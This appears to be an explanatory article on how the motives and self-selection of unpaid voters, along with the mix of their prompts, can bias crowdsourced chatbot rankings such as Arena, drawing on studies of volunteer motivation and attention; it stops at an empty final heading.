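# How the motives of unpaid voters bias crowdsourced chatbot rankings

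## How a visitor's vote becomes a model's rank

Crowdsourced chatbot rankings rank AI models by public vote. A visitor to a website types a question, reads answers from two language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) and picks the better one. Software turns many such choices into a score for each model. Nobody pays, selects or trains the visitors. Their reasons for coming affect what they ask, how carefully they read and which answers they like, and any of these can shift the ranking.

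The best-known site of this kind is Arena. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It was later renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. Wei-Lin Chiang, one of the founders, told the investment firm Felicis that Berkeley and Stanford students had each built an open chatbot and that "we wanted to prove that ours is better". The team first had ChatGPT grade the answers, but found this was not rigorous enough and asked the public to judge them instead.

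*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the project's founding paper, counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, or fewer than three votes per user. In June 2026 the company, Arena, put the total for the whole site at 82 million, which includes votes on models that make images, videos and websites. The text ranking alone held 9,241,799 votes on 427 models when Arena (2026) updated it on 22 November. The company claims tens of millions of visitors a month, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

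Arena incorporated in April 2025 and began selling evaluations to AI labs and other companies that September. According to IT之家, these evaluations use feedback from Arena's visitors. The Next Web (2026) quoted Anastasios Angelopoulos, another founder, as saying that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which pay people for judgments and supply them to AI developers. Arena's annualised revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 million in January 2026 to more than $100 million. Over roughly the same months, its valuation rose from $1.7 billion to $3.1 billion, as HedgeCo.Net reported in *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

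Many people rely on these rankings. On a 2024 conference poster, Chiang and colleagues listed Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the labs that had adopted the platform. In *Text Arena (Coding)*, the research group Epoch AI republishes Arena scores alongside other measures of AI ability. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that the scores were being used to judge billions of dollars of investment. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* credits the ranking with influence over funding, product launches and publicity.

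### One battle

Arena calls a single blind comparison a battle. Visitors can type any prompt they like, so one may ask for a wedding speech and the next for help with a broken spreadsheet. Chiang and colleagues chose not to set the questions because they wanted to give people a reason to use the free service and to collect questions that resemble real use. Arena sends the prompt to two models and shows their answers side by side, without the models' names. The visitor can keep talking to both models until one seems better.

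The visitor then sees four buttons: one for each model, one for "tie" and one for "both are bad". After the vote, the site shows which models wrote the answers. It then brings in new models for the next round, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026).

Voters compare two answers instead of marking each out of ten because Chiang and colleagues reasoned that thousands of strangers would never apply the same marking scheme, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. But a preference doesn't show whether either answer was any good. A "both are bad" vote does, but the early scoring code, which a user quoted in the Hugging Face forum thread *Human level representation?*, treated it the same as a "tie", as half a win for each model.

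In this type of rating system, a draw brings the two models' ratings closer by taking points from the higher-rated model and giving them to the lower-rated one, as *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) explains. This assumes that a draw is evidence of similar strength. It sometimes is, but almost any two models on the list would be likely to draw if someone asked for the capital of France.

In a battle, the person who asks the question also judges the answers. Askers know what they wanted, but this arrangement also means that self-selection (people deciding for themselves whether to take part) determines both the questions and the judges. Voting is also optional. LMArena, which in 2025 credited the quality of its votes to "intrinsic motivation", told visitors there was no pressure to vote if they were unsure. A person who reads both answers and leaves without voting has no effect on the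 ranking.

### Which votes count

Only blind votes affect a model's rank. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the public ranking excludes votes cast after the models' names appear and votes in Side by Side mode, where visitors choose the two models by name. In Direct mode, a visitor chats with one chosen model and ordinarily has nothing to vote on.

Since 2026 that last rule has had an exception, which changes who the voters are. In March Arena began converting 10% of direct chats into battles between two randomly drawn models, and on 12 May it started counting the resulting votes, as Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records. These voters came to talk to a model of their choice, not to compare models. Their prompts tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve programming. The data include no ties from these voters, because Arena drops the battles they skip. Arena says it made the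 change because more votes a day make the scores steadier.

Arena also discards some votes. It removes duplicates and conversations in which a model reveals its identity, since the vote is then no longer blind. Since September 2025 it has also discarded votes from users whose voting patterns look statistically anomalous. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears in the table. Unreleased models also appear in battles, under code names, but their scores stay private unless the developer releases the model.

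### From votes to points

To get from a pile of pairwise votes to a single list, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians have applied to paired comparisons since 1952. Each model gets one number for its strength. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

Two models of equal strength each have a probability of one half of winning, and the stronger model's probability approaches 1 as the difference grows. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The predictions depend only on differences in strength, so adding 50 to every model's strength would change none of them. The analyst therefore has to fix one model's strength at an arbitrary value and measure the others relative to it.

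Arena publishes the strengths on the scale that chess players know as Elo, which stretches the numbers so that 400 points means odds of ten to one:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))

| Lead in points | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% |
| 7 | 51.0% |
| 34 | 54.9% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

The small leads in the table come from the real ranking. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text list with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of the runner-up and 34 ahead of the model in fifteenth place. The top model should therefore beat the fifteenth about 55 times in 100. In the software category, the lead was a single point (Arena, 2026), or one or two extra wins in a thousand battles.

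The site originally used a running Elo score, as chess federations do, updating both models' ratings after every battle. The latest results keep changing a running score, so it never quite settles. A score fitted to all the votes at once becomes stable as votes accumulate, provided that each model has a fixed true strength, as Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) note in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*. Arena can also add terms to the fit to adjust for features such as an answer's length and formatting, which it calls style control.

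The formula is a strong simplification. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C 76% of the time, whatever the question and whoever is asking. Real votes may not fit this pattern. If one model is better at poetry and another at tax law, each model's score is an average over whatever mix of questions visitors asked.

### How precise a score is

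A different batch of visitors would have produced slightly different scores. Arena shows this variation with a confidence interval, the plus-or-minus figure beside each score. At the usual 95% level, if the voting were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting intervals would contain the value being estimated. Chiang and colleagues chose a method that remains valid in large samples even when the Bradley–Terry formula does not describe voters exactly. In that case, the interval is for the formula's best-fitting score, which may differ from the model's true quality.

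A rough calculation, which treats the opponents' scores as known and ignores ties, puts these intervals at about ±22 points for a model with 1,000 votes in close contests and about ±7 for one with 10,000. Halving the width requires four times as many votes, so reaching ±1 takes more than 450,000. A new model with Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes therefore has an interval wider than the gap between first and fifteenth place.

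For this reason Arena now publishes two kinds of rank. The raw rank sorts the models by score and never shows a tie. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst place a model could hold, given the intervals around all the models' scores. The best place is one more than the number of models whose lowest plausible score is above this model's highest. The worst place is one more than the number of other models whose highest plausible score is above this model's lowest. Two models whose spreads overlap are tied, even though the raw rank puts one above the other.

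Precision is also why Arena does not always show every pair of models equally often. Suppose two pairs are equally hard to call, but one has met 100 times and the other 10,000 times. One more vote reduces the uncertainty about the first pair roughly a thousand times as much as it would for the second. The rule in the 2024 paper picked each pair in proportion to how much another vote would reduce this uncertainty, which favours pairs with few votes and pairs whose contests are close. Commercial and practical considerations later influenced the sampling too. In 2025 the company said it showed new models and top-voted models more often, partly because visitors wanted to try them. Its current policy describes sampling of public models as typically uniform, with adjustments for the integrity of the ranking and for "overall user experience".

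To keep this from distorting the scores, Arena weights each vote by the inverse of the probability that its pair would appear. If one pair is ten times as likely to appear as another, each of its votes counts a tenth as much. Arena claims on its policy page that the scores therefore remain unbiased however it sets the sampling. That is reasonable as a claim about which pairs appear, but the weights don't correct for which people choose to vote.

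### Three kinds of error

A vote can go wrong in three ways. Each needs a different remedy, and the published interval accounts for only one of them.

Random error comes from chance differences in which pair of models a visitor gets, what they ask, and which way they click when undecided. It favours no particular model and shrinks as votes come in.

Systematic error pushes votes towards some models for reasons unrelated to what the ranking is supposed to measure, and it does not shrink as votes accumulate. If two models are equally good, but one vote in fifty goes to the first for some irrelevant reason and the other forty-nine split evenly, the first model wins 51% of the time. That gives it a 7-point lead, the same lead that Gemini 4 Carbon held in November 2026. Collecting a hundred times as many votes would narrow the confidence interval but leave the lead at 7 points.

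Arena has found errors of this sort in its own data. In the battles it had made out of direct chats, voters favoured the answer on the left. If the models are placed at random, that habit helps them all equally and mostly blurs the differences between them. A more serious bias was that models did better when they came from the same developer as the earlier part of the conversation, which gives an advantage to companies whose models people already like to chat with. Arena added a term to the fit for each bias to estimate and remove it. This correction is sound, but it works only for biases that somebody has thought to look for.

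An unrepresentative sample can mislead even when every vote is careful and sincere. For example, 60% of programmers might prefer model A while 60% of everyone else prefers model B. If programmers are a third of the people the ranking is meant to represent but cast two thirds of the votes, A will finish 23 rating points ahead of B when it should be 23 points behind. Filtering out bad votes wouldn't fix this, because none of the votes are mistaken.

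Whether a sample is unrepresentative depends on whom it should represent, and Arena has been vague about this. Chiang and colleagues' poster named "human satisfaction" as the ultimate measure, and the company has said that its ranking shows which models "people genuinely prefer". Arena's *FAQ* mentions AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but gives no proportions.

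## Why people compare chatbots for free, and how motive affects their care

Arena argues that its votes are high-quality because it doesn't pay its voters. Without payment or any other outside incentive, LMArena wrote, votes "come from intrinsic motivation", meaning that people vote because the activity itself interests them. The company also said its voters include experts "you can't hire through labeling firms". *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of research on chatbots' false statements, repeats this almost word for word as a fact about the site.

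The argument depends on the assumptions that unpaid people vote out of interest and that interested people vote carefully. Lack of payment doesn't establish either one, because a visitor can want something other than money from Arena, and even an enthusiast can skim the responses.

### Coming for the answers

In December 2024, Zhao, Rush and Goyal argued in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that people use chatbot-ranking sites mainly for free and easy access to language models. Visitors come to get their own questions answered, and nothing on the site rewards a careful vote. The researchers therefore assumed that some visitors vote with little or no effort to judge, and simulated how this would damage the ranking. They could not say how many votes are careless, because no study had described the incentives or behaviour of an average Arena user.

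Nobody appears to have published such a study since. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) comes closest. It surveyed 388 active users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and four other chatbots about why they had adopted them and what frustrated them. But people's reasons for adopting a chatbot may have little to do with why someone would judge two anonymous ones.

Some of Arena's own statements support Zhao and colleagues. In the same post where it credited votes to intrinsic motivation, the company wrote that its visitors were "here to explore the best and newest AI models". Around its second anniversary in 2025, LMArena reported more than 3 million votes but tens of millions of battles. If the two figures cover the same battles, no more than about one battle in five ended in a vote.

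That counts against the claim that visitors come to judge, but it may be good for the ranking. Someone who only wants an answer has no need to vote, so many of the people who don't care about judging may not vote. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), which analyses Arena's public data, notes that the votes reflect both a decision to use the site and a decision to vote. Free access explains why people use the site, but not why a minority of them vote.

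Wanting the answer can also make a person careful. Someone with a broken spreadsheet will probably try both formulas and see which one works, so they may cast a good vote even if they have no interest in ranking chatbots. Someone who types a riddle just to see what happens has less reason to read the answers to the end. Arena has published no figures on how many of its voters are like either of these two.

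### What bored volunteers do

Researchers have measured the link between motive and care on LabintheWild, another site that relies on unpaid visitors. It runs short online experiments and gives participants a personal result at the end, such as a description of their thinking style. In *Types of Motivation Affect Study Selection, Attention, and Dropouts in Online Experiments*, Jun, Hsieh and Reinecke (2017) first asked 178 visitors why they were taking part. Two coders sorted the replies into five motives: boredom, comparing oneself with others, fun, helping science and learning about oneself. Later participants rated how much each motive applied to them on a five-point scale.

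The final data covered 7,674 people, with an average age of 24, in three experiments that ran for about three months in 2016 and 2017. In one, people rated the look of websites. In another, they picked related words from sets of three, and in the third, they tried to make out shapes whose colour gradually blended into the background. Most people had several motives. Fun and self-learning averaged 4 or more out of 5 in every experiment, and science averaged a little under 4. Boredom averaged 3.1, making it a moderate motive even on a site that exists for research.

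Jun and colleagues checked for carelessness in three ways. The consent form included an attention check, a sentence that asked people to click on a particular word to show that they were reading. At the end of the experiment, participants rated four statements about how much they had enjoyed it. One was reversed ("I thought this was a boring task"), so a person who gave all four the same rating had probably not read them. Survey researchers call this satisficing, or giving an answer just good enough to finish. The site also recorded who dropped out.

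The table shows how the odds of each behaviour changed with each extra point on a motive's scale, when the other motives and the choice of experiment stayed the same. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio above 1 means more careless behaviour.

| Motive | Failing the attention check | Giving identical answers | Dropping out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | 1.44 | 1.20 | 1.06 |
| Comparison | 0.92 | 1.14 | 0.98 |
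| Fun | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Science | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Self-learning | 1.14 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

Boredom is the only motive with a ratio above 1 in every column. When Jun and colleagues adjusted for age and gender, its ratio for failing the attention check barely changed, to 1.40, and its link with identical answers remained. Its weaker link with dropping out disappeared, perhaps because bored participants tended to be young. After the adjustment, only an interest in science still predicted who would finish.

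The attention-check figure is easy to misread because it describes odds rather than probabilities, and only 7.6% of the 1,999 people who saw the check passed. In a group with that pass rate, one more point of boredom would lower the rate to about 5.4%. Moving from 1 to 5 on the boredom scale would raise the odds of failing more than fourfold. Giving identical answers was much rarer than failing the check, at about 10% of participants.

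People who came for fun were not more careless. They were less likely to give identical answers, and their other two ratios were also below 1. If the same holds on Arena, visitors who are killing time may be a problem, but those who treat the site as entertainment are not.

Motives and boredom had surprisingly little effect on the experiments' results. In the website experiment, people who wanted to compare themselves with others were slightly less consistent when they rated the same page twice. In the colour experiment, people who came for fun, science or comparison were slightly more accurate. Each effect was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much participants typically differ. Motive had no detectable effect on the thinking-style results, and boredom had none in any of the three experiments.

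The explanation suggested by Jun and colleagues is that attention and motive may matter less when a task is purely a matter of taste and each item stands on its own. Choosing between two wedding speeches is close to that kind of task. Choosing between two long programs, one of which has an error near the end, is more like the colour test, which had right answers. In that test, people who passed the attention check got 57.4 of 84 items right, against 55.2 for those who failed. The gap is small, but a careless voter can miss more in a battle than in a coloured shape.

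The 7.6% pass rate should not be applied to Arena. People habitually click through consent forms, and a person can ignore one and then read two answers closely. LabintheWild's volunteers also worked through items that a researcher had set, while Arena's visitors write their own questions. But Arena's unpaid voters, like LabintheWild's volunteers, have a mixture of motives that affects how they behave, and a single voter may be curious, helpful and bored at once.

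The mix of motives also depends on how a site advertises itself. LabintheWild invited people to its word experiment with "What is your thinking style?", and each extra point of interest in learning about oneself raised the odds of choosing that experiment by 64%. The colour experiment, which offered to guess people's age, drew those who wanted fun. Arena's promise of the newest models presumably also attracts people with particular motives, and its decision to count battles created from direct chats may have changed the mix again.

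### Interest is not accuracy

Two experiments with volunteers come closer to testing whether interest produces good answers. Vinogradov and Shadrina (2013), in *Non-monetary incentives in online experiments*, used a standard puzzle about risk. Participants imagine two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. One has 50 of each colour, and the mix in the other is unknown. They say which urn they would draw from if a black ball won a prize, and which if a red ball did. Most people prefer the urn with the known mix, which received 73% to 77% of choices in the earlier studies used as a benchmark.

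Vinogradov and Shadrina put the puzzle online in 2011, told people there was no prize, and let them quit after any screen. A thousand people answered the first screen. The 765 who finished favoured the known urn in 74% of their choices, much as in the benchmark studies. The 219 who quit right after the first screen favoured it in 59% of theirs.

The gap could come from guessing, since people who guess pick the known urn half the time. If every quitter either guessed or answered as the finishers did, about six in ten quitters would have guessed. This estimate is only illustrative, because Vinogradov and Shadrina inferred motivation from who finished, and people who quit may have had different attitudes to risk. Still, first answers from volunteers who were about to leave were less informative, and a researcher who kept only the first screen could not have told the two groups apart.

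Arena is in roughly that researcher's position. Chiang and colleagues counted fewer than three votes per user, so many voters must stop after one or two. Some stop because they have the answer they came for, and others because they lose interest, perhaps before they have finished reading. Arena counts votes from both groups equally.

Lyons and Zhang (2019), in *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, tried to change volunteers' behaviour by telling them more about the work. They ran their experiment on Zooniverse, a website where the public classifies images for scientists. Volunteers answered six questions about each photograph of African grazing land, such as whether it showed trees or animals. The project had three versions, and Zooniverse emailed a random 1,100 volunteers about each. The first version was plain, the second added a sentence or so about what the results would achieve,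 and the third added a similar note about the labour saved for the researchers. A total of 197 people took part.

Volunteers on the plain version got all six questions right for 35% of images, compared with 49% for those who had read about the results and 45% for those who had read about the labour, although the improvement in the labour group could be chance. Both of these groups also classified fewer images than volunteers on the plain version, who classified more than twice as many as the labour group. After Lyons and Zhang weighted the work by its accuracy, they found no clear difference between the versions in how much useful work each person had done.

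Lyons and Zhang could not tell whether the extra sentences made people try harder or attracted different people. Either would matter on Arena, which publishes the number of votes but not their accuracy. A site that judged the three versions by volume would have chosen the plain one, whose answers were the least accurate. That might be the right choice if there are enough volunteers, since they calculated that with 260 people per version, the plain one would also have produced a significantly larger amount of accurate work than the labour one.

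Their survey of the volunteers bears more directly on Arena's claim. Almost all who replied said they took part because they liked contributing to science, which is an intrinsic motive. Yet even the most accurate group made at least one mistake on about half the images. Interest in the work therefore did not guarantee good judgments, although fewer than half of the volunteers answered the survey, and photographs of dry grassland are hard to judge.

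### The contest and the reveal

Arena has partly turned the comparison of chatbots into a game. It describes its site as "designed like a tournament", and the word "battle" also suggests a contest. The visitor judges two unnamed chatbots and declares the result.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that hiding the models' names until after the vote keeps people from judging a model by its reputation. But it also makes learning the names a small reward for voting. A visitor who wonders which company wrote the better answer has to vote to find out, but can click any of the four buttons without reading the answers. Arena's statement that voters have no external incentive is therefore slightly wrong.

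It is not known how much showing the chatbots' names after a vote affects voters' care. It may attract people who have compared the answers closely and want to check a guess. It may equally tempt people who have read two lines of each answer to vote just to see the names. Arena could test this by letting a random group of visitors see the names without voting. If many of them stopped voting, curiosity about the names had been producing those votes, and Arena could compare the group's remaining votes with the usual ones.

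The chance to use unreleased models gives people who follow the industry another reason to take part. By its second anniversary, Arena had run more than 300 tests of models before their release. These models appear under code names, and enthusiasts try to identify them. OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared as "summit", and a Google image model as "Nano Banana", according to Wikipedia's *Arena (AI platform)*. Early access probably attracts knowledgeable people, but it also attracts people who are hunting for a particular model and may care little about the other answer on the screen.

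Unlike many volunteer science projects, Arena does not appear to give voters points or rank them against one another. *Scientists@Home*, a study of what drives participation in such projects, notes that they often measure each volunteer's contribution and show it to the others, and that one benefit to volunteers is a good reputation. Volunteers risk that reputation by being careless if the public record measures quality, but they have a reason to hurry if it counts only votes.

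Scores can also change what people are trying to do. Duersch and colleagues (2009), whose work Vinogradov and Shadrina set out to challenge, found that offering a high score with no cash attached distorted results in online experiments. A player who wants to win will look for whatever earns points. Nobody knows which chatbot answer a given person ought to prefer, so the easiest things to score are how often people vote and how often they agree with the majority. Rewarding agreement would be worse than rewarding nothing, because it would encourage people to hide the differences in taste that the vote is supposed to record.

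### What payment changes

Paying people makes them somewhat more careful. In *Pay Attention, Please*, August and Reinecke (2019) gave the same test to 272 LabintheWild volunteers and 97 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The workers received $2 each, and all had approval ratings of at least 99% from earlier jobs. The test had 30 pattern puzzles like those in IQ tests, with an attention check on a break page before the main questions.

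The paid workers passed the check more often than the volunteers (36% versus 23%) and were much less likely to drop out. But August and Reinecke found that the workers scored 1.86 points lower out of 30 on the puzzles, after allowing for age, gender, education, whether people came from an English-speaking country and whether they had passed the check.

This is surprising, because people who passed the check generally scored higher than those who failed. August and Reinecke suggest that experienced workers have learned to spot attention checks, since failing one can cost them their pay. Workers earned nothing extra for a better puzzle score, so they had reason to give up sooner on hard puzzles. Volunteers had come to find out their score, so they took care over the puzzles.

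The two groups differed in more than pay, and August and Reinecke did not assign people to them at random, so the experiment cannot show the effect of payment alone. Earlier comparisons had mixed results. August and Reinecke cite Borromeo and colleagues (2016), who found that volunteers extracted data accurately in both simple and complex tasks, while paid workers were less accurate in the complex ones. Other researchers found that paid workers could match volunteers, and work faster, with the right incentives. In a task that asked for subjective ratings, which is closer to what Arena does, volunteers generally gave more reliable answers than paid workers. That advantage disappeared when the researchers looked only at workers with long and nearly perfect records, so choosing the right people may matter more than whether they are paid.

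Paying people may also weaken the interest that brought them in. The psychologists Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan reviewed 128 experiments on this in 1999. When experimenters promised a tangible reward for an interesting task, people generally spent less of their free time on it afterwards, while praise had the opposite effect. These experiments mostly measured whether people kept going without the reward, rather than how well they did the work. If Arena paid its voters for a while and then stopped, it might end up with fewer volunteers than it had at the start.

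When Vinogradov and Shadrina tested a prize themselves, they found no clear effect on the answers. In 2012 they put the urn puzzle online again with a £100 lottery prize and recorded who left an email address to enter the draw. Those who left one chose the known urn 64% of the time, compared with 63% for those who didn't. Finishers again chose it more often than quitters, by 64% to 57%, but with only 81 quitters, the difference could be chance. Oddly, the finishers' answers were further from the benchmark studies than those of the unpaid finishers a year earlier, but the two groups were different people, so the prize may not have caused the difference.

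### Yupp's experiment with rewards

A company called Yupp tried paying the public to compare chatbots. It launched in June 2025 with $33 million from investors and offered more than 500 models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025). Users typed a prompt, received two or more answers, and earned credits for choosing the best one and giving reasons.

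Yupp's users spent credits on prompts and earned them back by rating answers, according to the start-up newsletter Failory. They could also exchange credits for cash. In *This AI chatbot pays per prompt*, a Tom's Guide reporter found that each round of feedback produced a digital scratch card worth up to 250 credits, or 25 cents. The reporter made $6 in about half an hour. Yupp limited withdrawals to $10 a day and $50 a month.

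This gave a reason to vote to two groups who have little reason to do so on Arena. People who want only free answers can ignore Arena's buttons, but on Yupp they needed credits to continue and had to rate answers to earn them. People who wanted the cash had a reason to rate even when they had no question to ask.

According to SiliconANGLE, Yupp was supposed to give users more credits for better feedback. But it is hard to see how a company could judge the quality of feedback about which answer somebody likes. The Tom's Guide reporter noticed that ticking more of the feedback options earned more credits, and that two equally useful pieces of feedback could pay very different amounts. If the reporter's impression was right, users could earn more by ticking more boxes, whether or not they thought any harder, though one reporter's single session can't establish how the formula worked. Yupp also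 gave bonuses for streaks of use.

Some people did approach Yupp as a source of income. Within days of the launch, an anonymous post titled *The Ultimate Guide to Contributing Value to Yupp.ai* (2025) appeared, addressed to "degens", slang for cryptocurrency gamblers. It advised readers to stand out by giving rich and consistent feedback and warned them against mindless repetition. This reasonable advice may have improved what they submitted, but it also told them how to look like good evaluators to the company handing out the credits.

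The company's chief executive, Pankaj Gupta, acknowledged that "feedback from one user may or may not be reliable" but said that combining millions of users would produce powerful signals. Combining feedback averages out random mistakes, but not a habit that the reward encourages, such as hurrying and picking whichever answer looks more impressive at a glance.

Yupp's lead investor, a16z crypto, argued in *Investing in Yupp* that recording feedback with cryptographic signatures would assure AI developers of its quality and origin. A signature can show which account submitted a vote and that nobody altered it later, but not whether the account's owner read the answers.

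A more promising idea is to check users against comparisons with fairly predictable outcomes. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers are impractical with anonymous members of the public. It proposes showing users answers from two models, one known to be better, and treating a preference for the stronger model as a sign of care. Over many comparisons, a person who clicks at random will choose the stronger model about half the time, and an attentive person should choose it more often. But someone with unusual tastes will also score badly, so a site that discounted low scorers would lose sincere votes along with careless ones.

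Yupp paid users small sums to compare chatbots, but it does not appear to have published any measure of how reliable their feedback was. It closed on 31 March 2026, after signing up 1.3 million users and offering 800 models. The founders said that they had not reached "a strong enough product-market fit", meaning that too few customers wanted the product, partly because AI models had improved so rapidly, according to TechCrunch's *Yupp.ai shuts down less than a year after launching with $33M*. IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026) adds that some AI labs had paid for Yupp's evaluations. Yupp's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether rewards spoil people's judgment.

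## Who votes and what they ask

Self-selection affects both who judges on Arena and what they ask. If Arena gave its current visitors a balanced list of questions, the same self-selected people would still judge the answers. Inviting a random sample of the public to ask anything would change both the judges and the questions.

Researchers know far more about what Arena's voters ask than about who they are, because Arena has released hundreds of thousands of their conversations but very little information about them.

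### The voters

Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (2025), the economist El Hadi Caoui similarly describes them as researchers, engineers and technically engaged early adopters. Both descriptions are plausible, but neither is based on a survey. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues note in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) that voters are anonymous and that the released data can be used to group them only by the language of their prompts. Nobody appears to have published figures on voters' age, sex, occupation or country.

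English made up 77% of conversations in the data to January 2024, Chinese 5%, and no other language reached 2%. LMArena (2025) found that English had fallen to slightly more than half of battles from April to July 2025. Among votes on 23 models from the same months, Khalaf and colleagues counted 26,172 for English prompts, 4,842 for Polish, 3,530 for Russian and 2,565 for Chinese.

Polish ranks second, which is surprising because Chinese has more than twenty times as many speakers. Perhaps Arena had good publicity in Poland, or Chinese speakers had other sites to use. A language's share of the votes does not reflect its share of the world's population. Language is also a poor guide to a voter's country, because a programmer in Warsaw or Mumbai may well type in English.

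A small group of voters has a large influence. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, which covers about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, found that the most active 1% of voter identifiers cast 22% of them. If that means 1% of the roughly 398,000 identifiers in the sample, about 4,000 identifiers cast some 70 votes each, while the rest averaged 2.5. Identifiers seen over at least a month made up 6% of the total but cast 29% of the votes.

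Arena derived each identifier from the network address of the vote, so a university or office may appear as one very busy voter, and someone who votes from home and from a phone may appear as two. The true concentration could therefore be higher or lower than 22%. Either way, the ranking weights people by how often they vote, so an enthusiast with 70 votes counts as much as 28 ordinary visitors.

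In May 2025, LMArena made repeat voting easier by letting visitors continue a conversation with two new models after each vote. LMArena found one session with 118 votes, and about 30% of votes came after the first one in a session. When LMArena described its mix of topics and languages, it counted each session once so that long sessions would not be over-represented, but it counts every vote in the ranking.

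Counting the later votes lowered the scores of every Gemini model and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. The conversations, rather than the voters, may have caused this. Each new pair of models inherits the previous winner's answer, and Gemini models did better when that answer came from another Gemini model.

### The questions

About 30% of 135,634 Arena prompts from April to July 2025 concerned programming and AI. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted the prompts into 400 small topics, then combined those into broader ones. Arena's founders argued that its prompts were diverse. Chiang and colleagues had software group them by topic and found 600 clusters, from poetry to medical questions, with the largest holding only 1% of the prompts. But many small clusters can belong to the same large subject.

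Caoui sorted Arena's English battles into the categories that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT conversations, which allows a comparison with a much larger public.

| Topic | June–August 2024 | April–July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking information | 33.1% | 40.5% |
| Writing | 23.3% | 14.1% |
| Practical guidance | 10.1% | 19.0% |
| Coding | 14.0% | 13.1% |
| Maths | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Casual conversation | 4.3% | 3.9% |
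| Other | 4.0% | 5.4% |

Coding and maths together fell from 25% of Arena's English battles to 17%, and from 12% of ChatGPT conversations to 5% between 2024 and 2025. Their share on Arena therefore went from about twice their share on ChatGPT to more than three times. Caoui's coding share is lower than the figure from Jung and colleagues because he left out other languages and defined the category more narrowly. ChatGPT is also an imperfect comparison, since many programmers use specialised coding tools.

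Arena's prompts are also fairly difficult. LMArena classified about a third of them as hard in 2025, and the shares of hard prompts and coding prompts both rose substantially after the redesign in May. Differences between models are harder to see on easy questions. Chiang and colleagues gave GPT-4 and the weaker Llama 2 the same 30 prompts on each of several topics and had another model judge the answers. GPT-4 won 97% of the contests on programming games in Python but only 53% of those on film recommendations, which correspond to leads of about 590 and 23 points on Arena's scale. The exact figures are unreliable with only 30 prompts per topic, but a site whose users mostly asked for film recommendations would clearly have scored the two models much closer together.

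Model rankings also depend on the topic. Jung and colleagues compared the ranking within each of 53 topics with the overall ranking, using a correlation that equals 1 when the two match exactly. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance, 0.70 for building web pages and 0.60 for processing data. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, ranked 19th overall but first in maths, where it won 138 contests and lost 30.

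Some of these differences must be due to chance, because anyone who checks dozens of models on 53 topics will find a few odd results. But MiniMax-M1's record in maths is too lopsided to be due to chance.

### Riddles, greetings and repeats

Some visitors type questions whose answers they don't need. The best-known example is "How many 'r's are there in strawberry?", which language models used to get wrong. Jung and colleagues found it 205 times, with small changes of wording, along with more than 1,000 prompts that were only a greeting, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of the greeting battles, compared with 72.5% of all battles, even though the two replies to a greeting were often about equally good.

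A riddle can be a good test because the voter usually knows the answer, but it measures a skill that few people need from a chatbot. *What’s up with Llama 3?* (2024), an analysis by LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, found that Meta's Llama 3 did worse against other leading models on closed reasoning questions, many of them logic puzzles and word problems. A crowd that liked to test models with puzzles would therefore have ranked Llama 3 lower than a crowd that wanted help with emails.

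Repeated prompts are a relatively small problem. LMArena's *How Many User Prompts are New?* examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and found that roughly 75% of each day's prompts differed significantly from anything typed on an earlier day. The repeats were mostly greetings, well-known test questions, and people trying the same prompt on several pairs of models. In battles between Llama 3 and other top models, about 9% of the prompts were duplicates, and LMSYS found that removing them made no significant difference to Llama 3's win rate. In the 2025 data, the strawberry question accounts for about one battle in 660, and greetings for fewer than one in 100. Programming prompts make up a large share and could affect the ranking far more.

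Most conversations are also short, averaging 1.3 turns (a turn is one message and its reply) both in the data to January 2024 and in Caoui's later data. Since every conversation has at least one turn, at least about 70% must have ended after the first reply. Arena voters therefore mostly reward a good first reply, and their votes provide little evidence of whether a model asks useful questions or keeps track of a long discussion.

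### A paid and balanced sample

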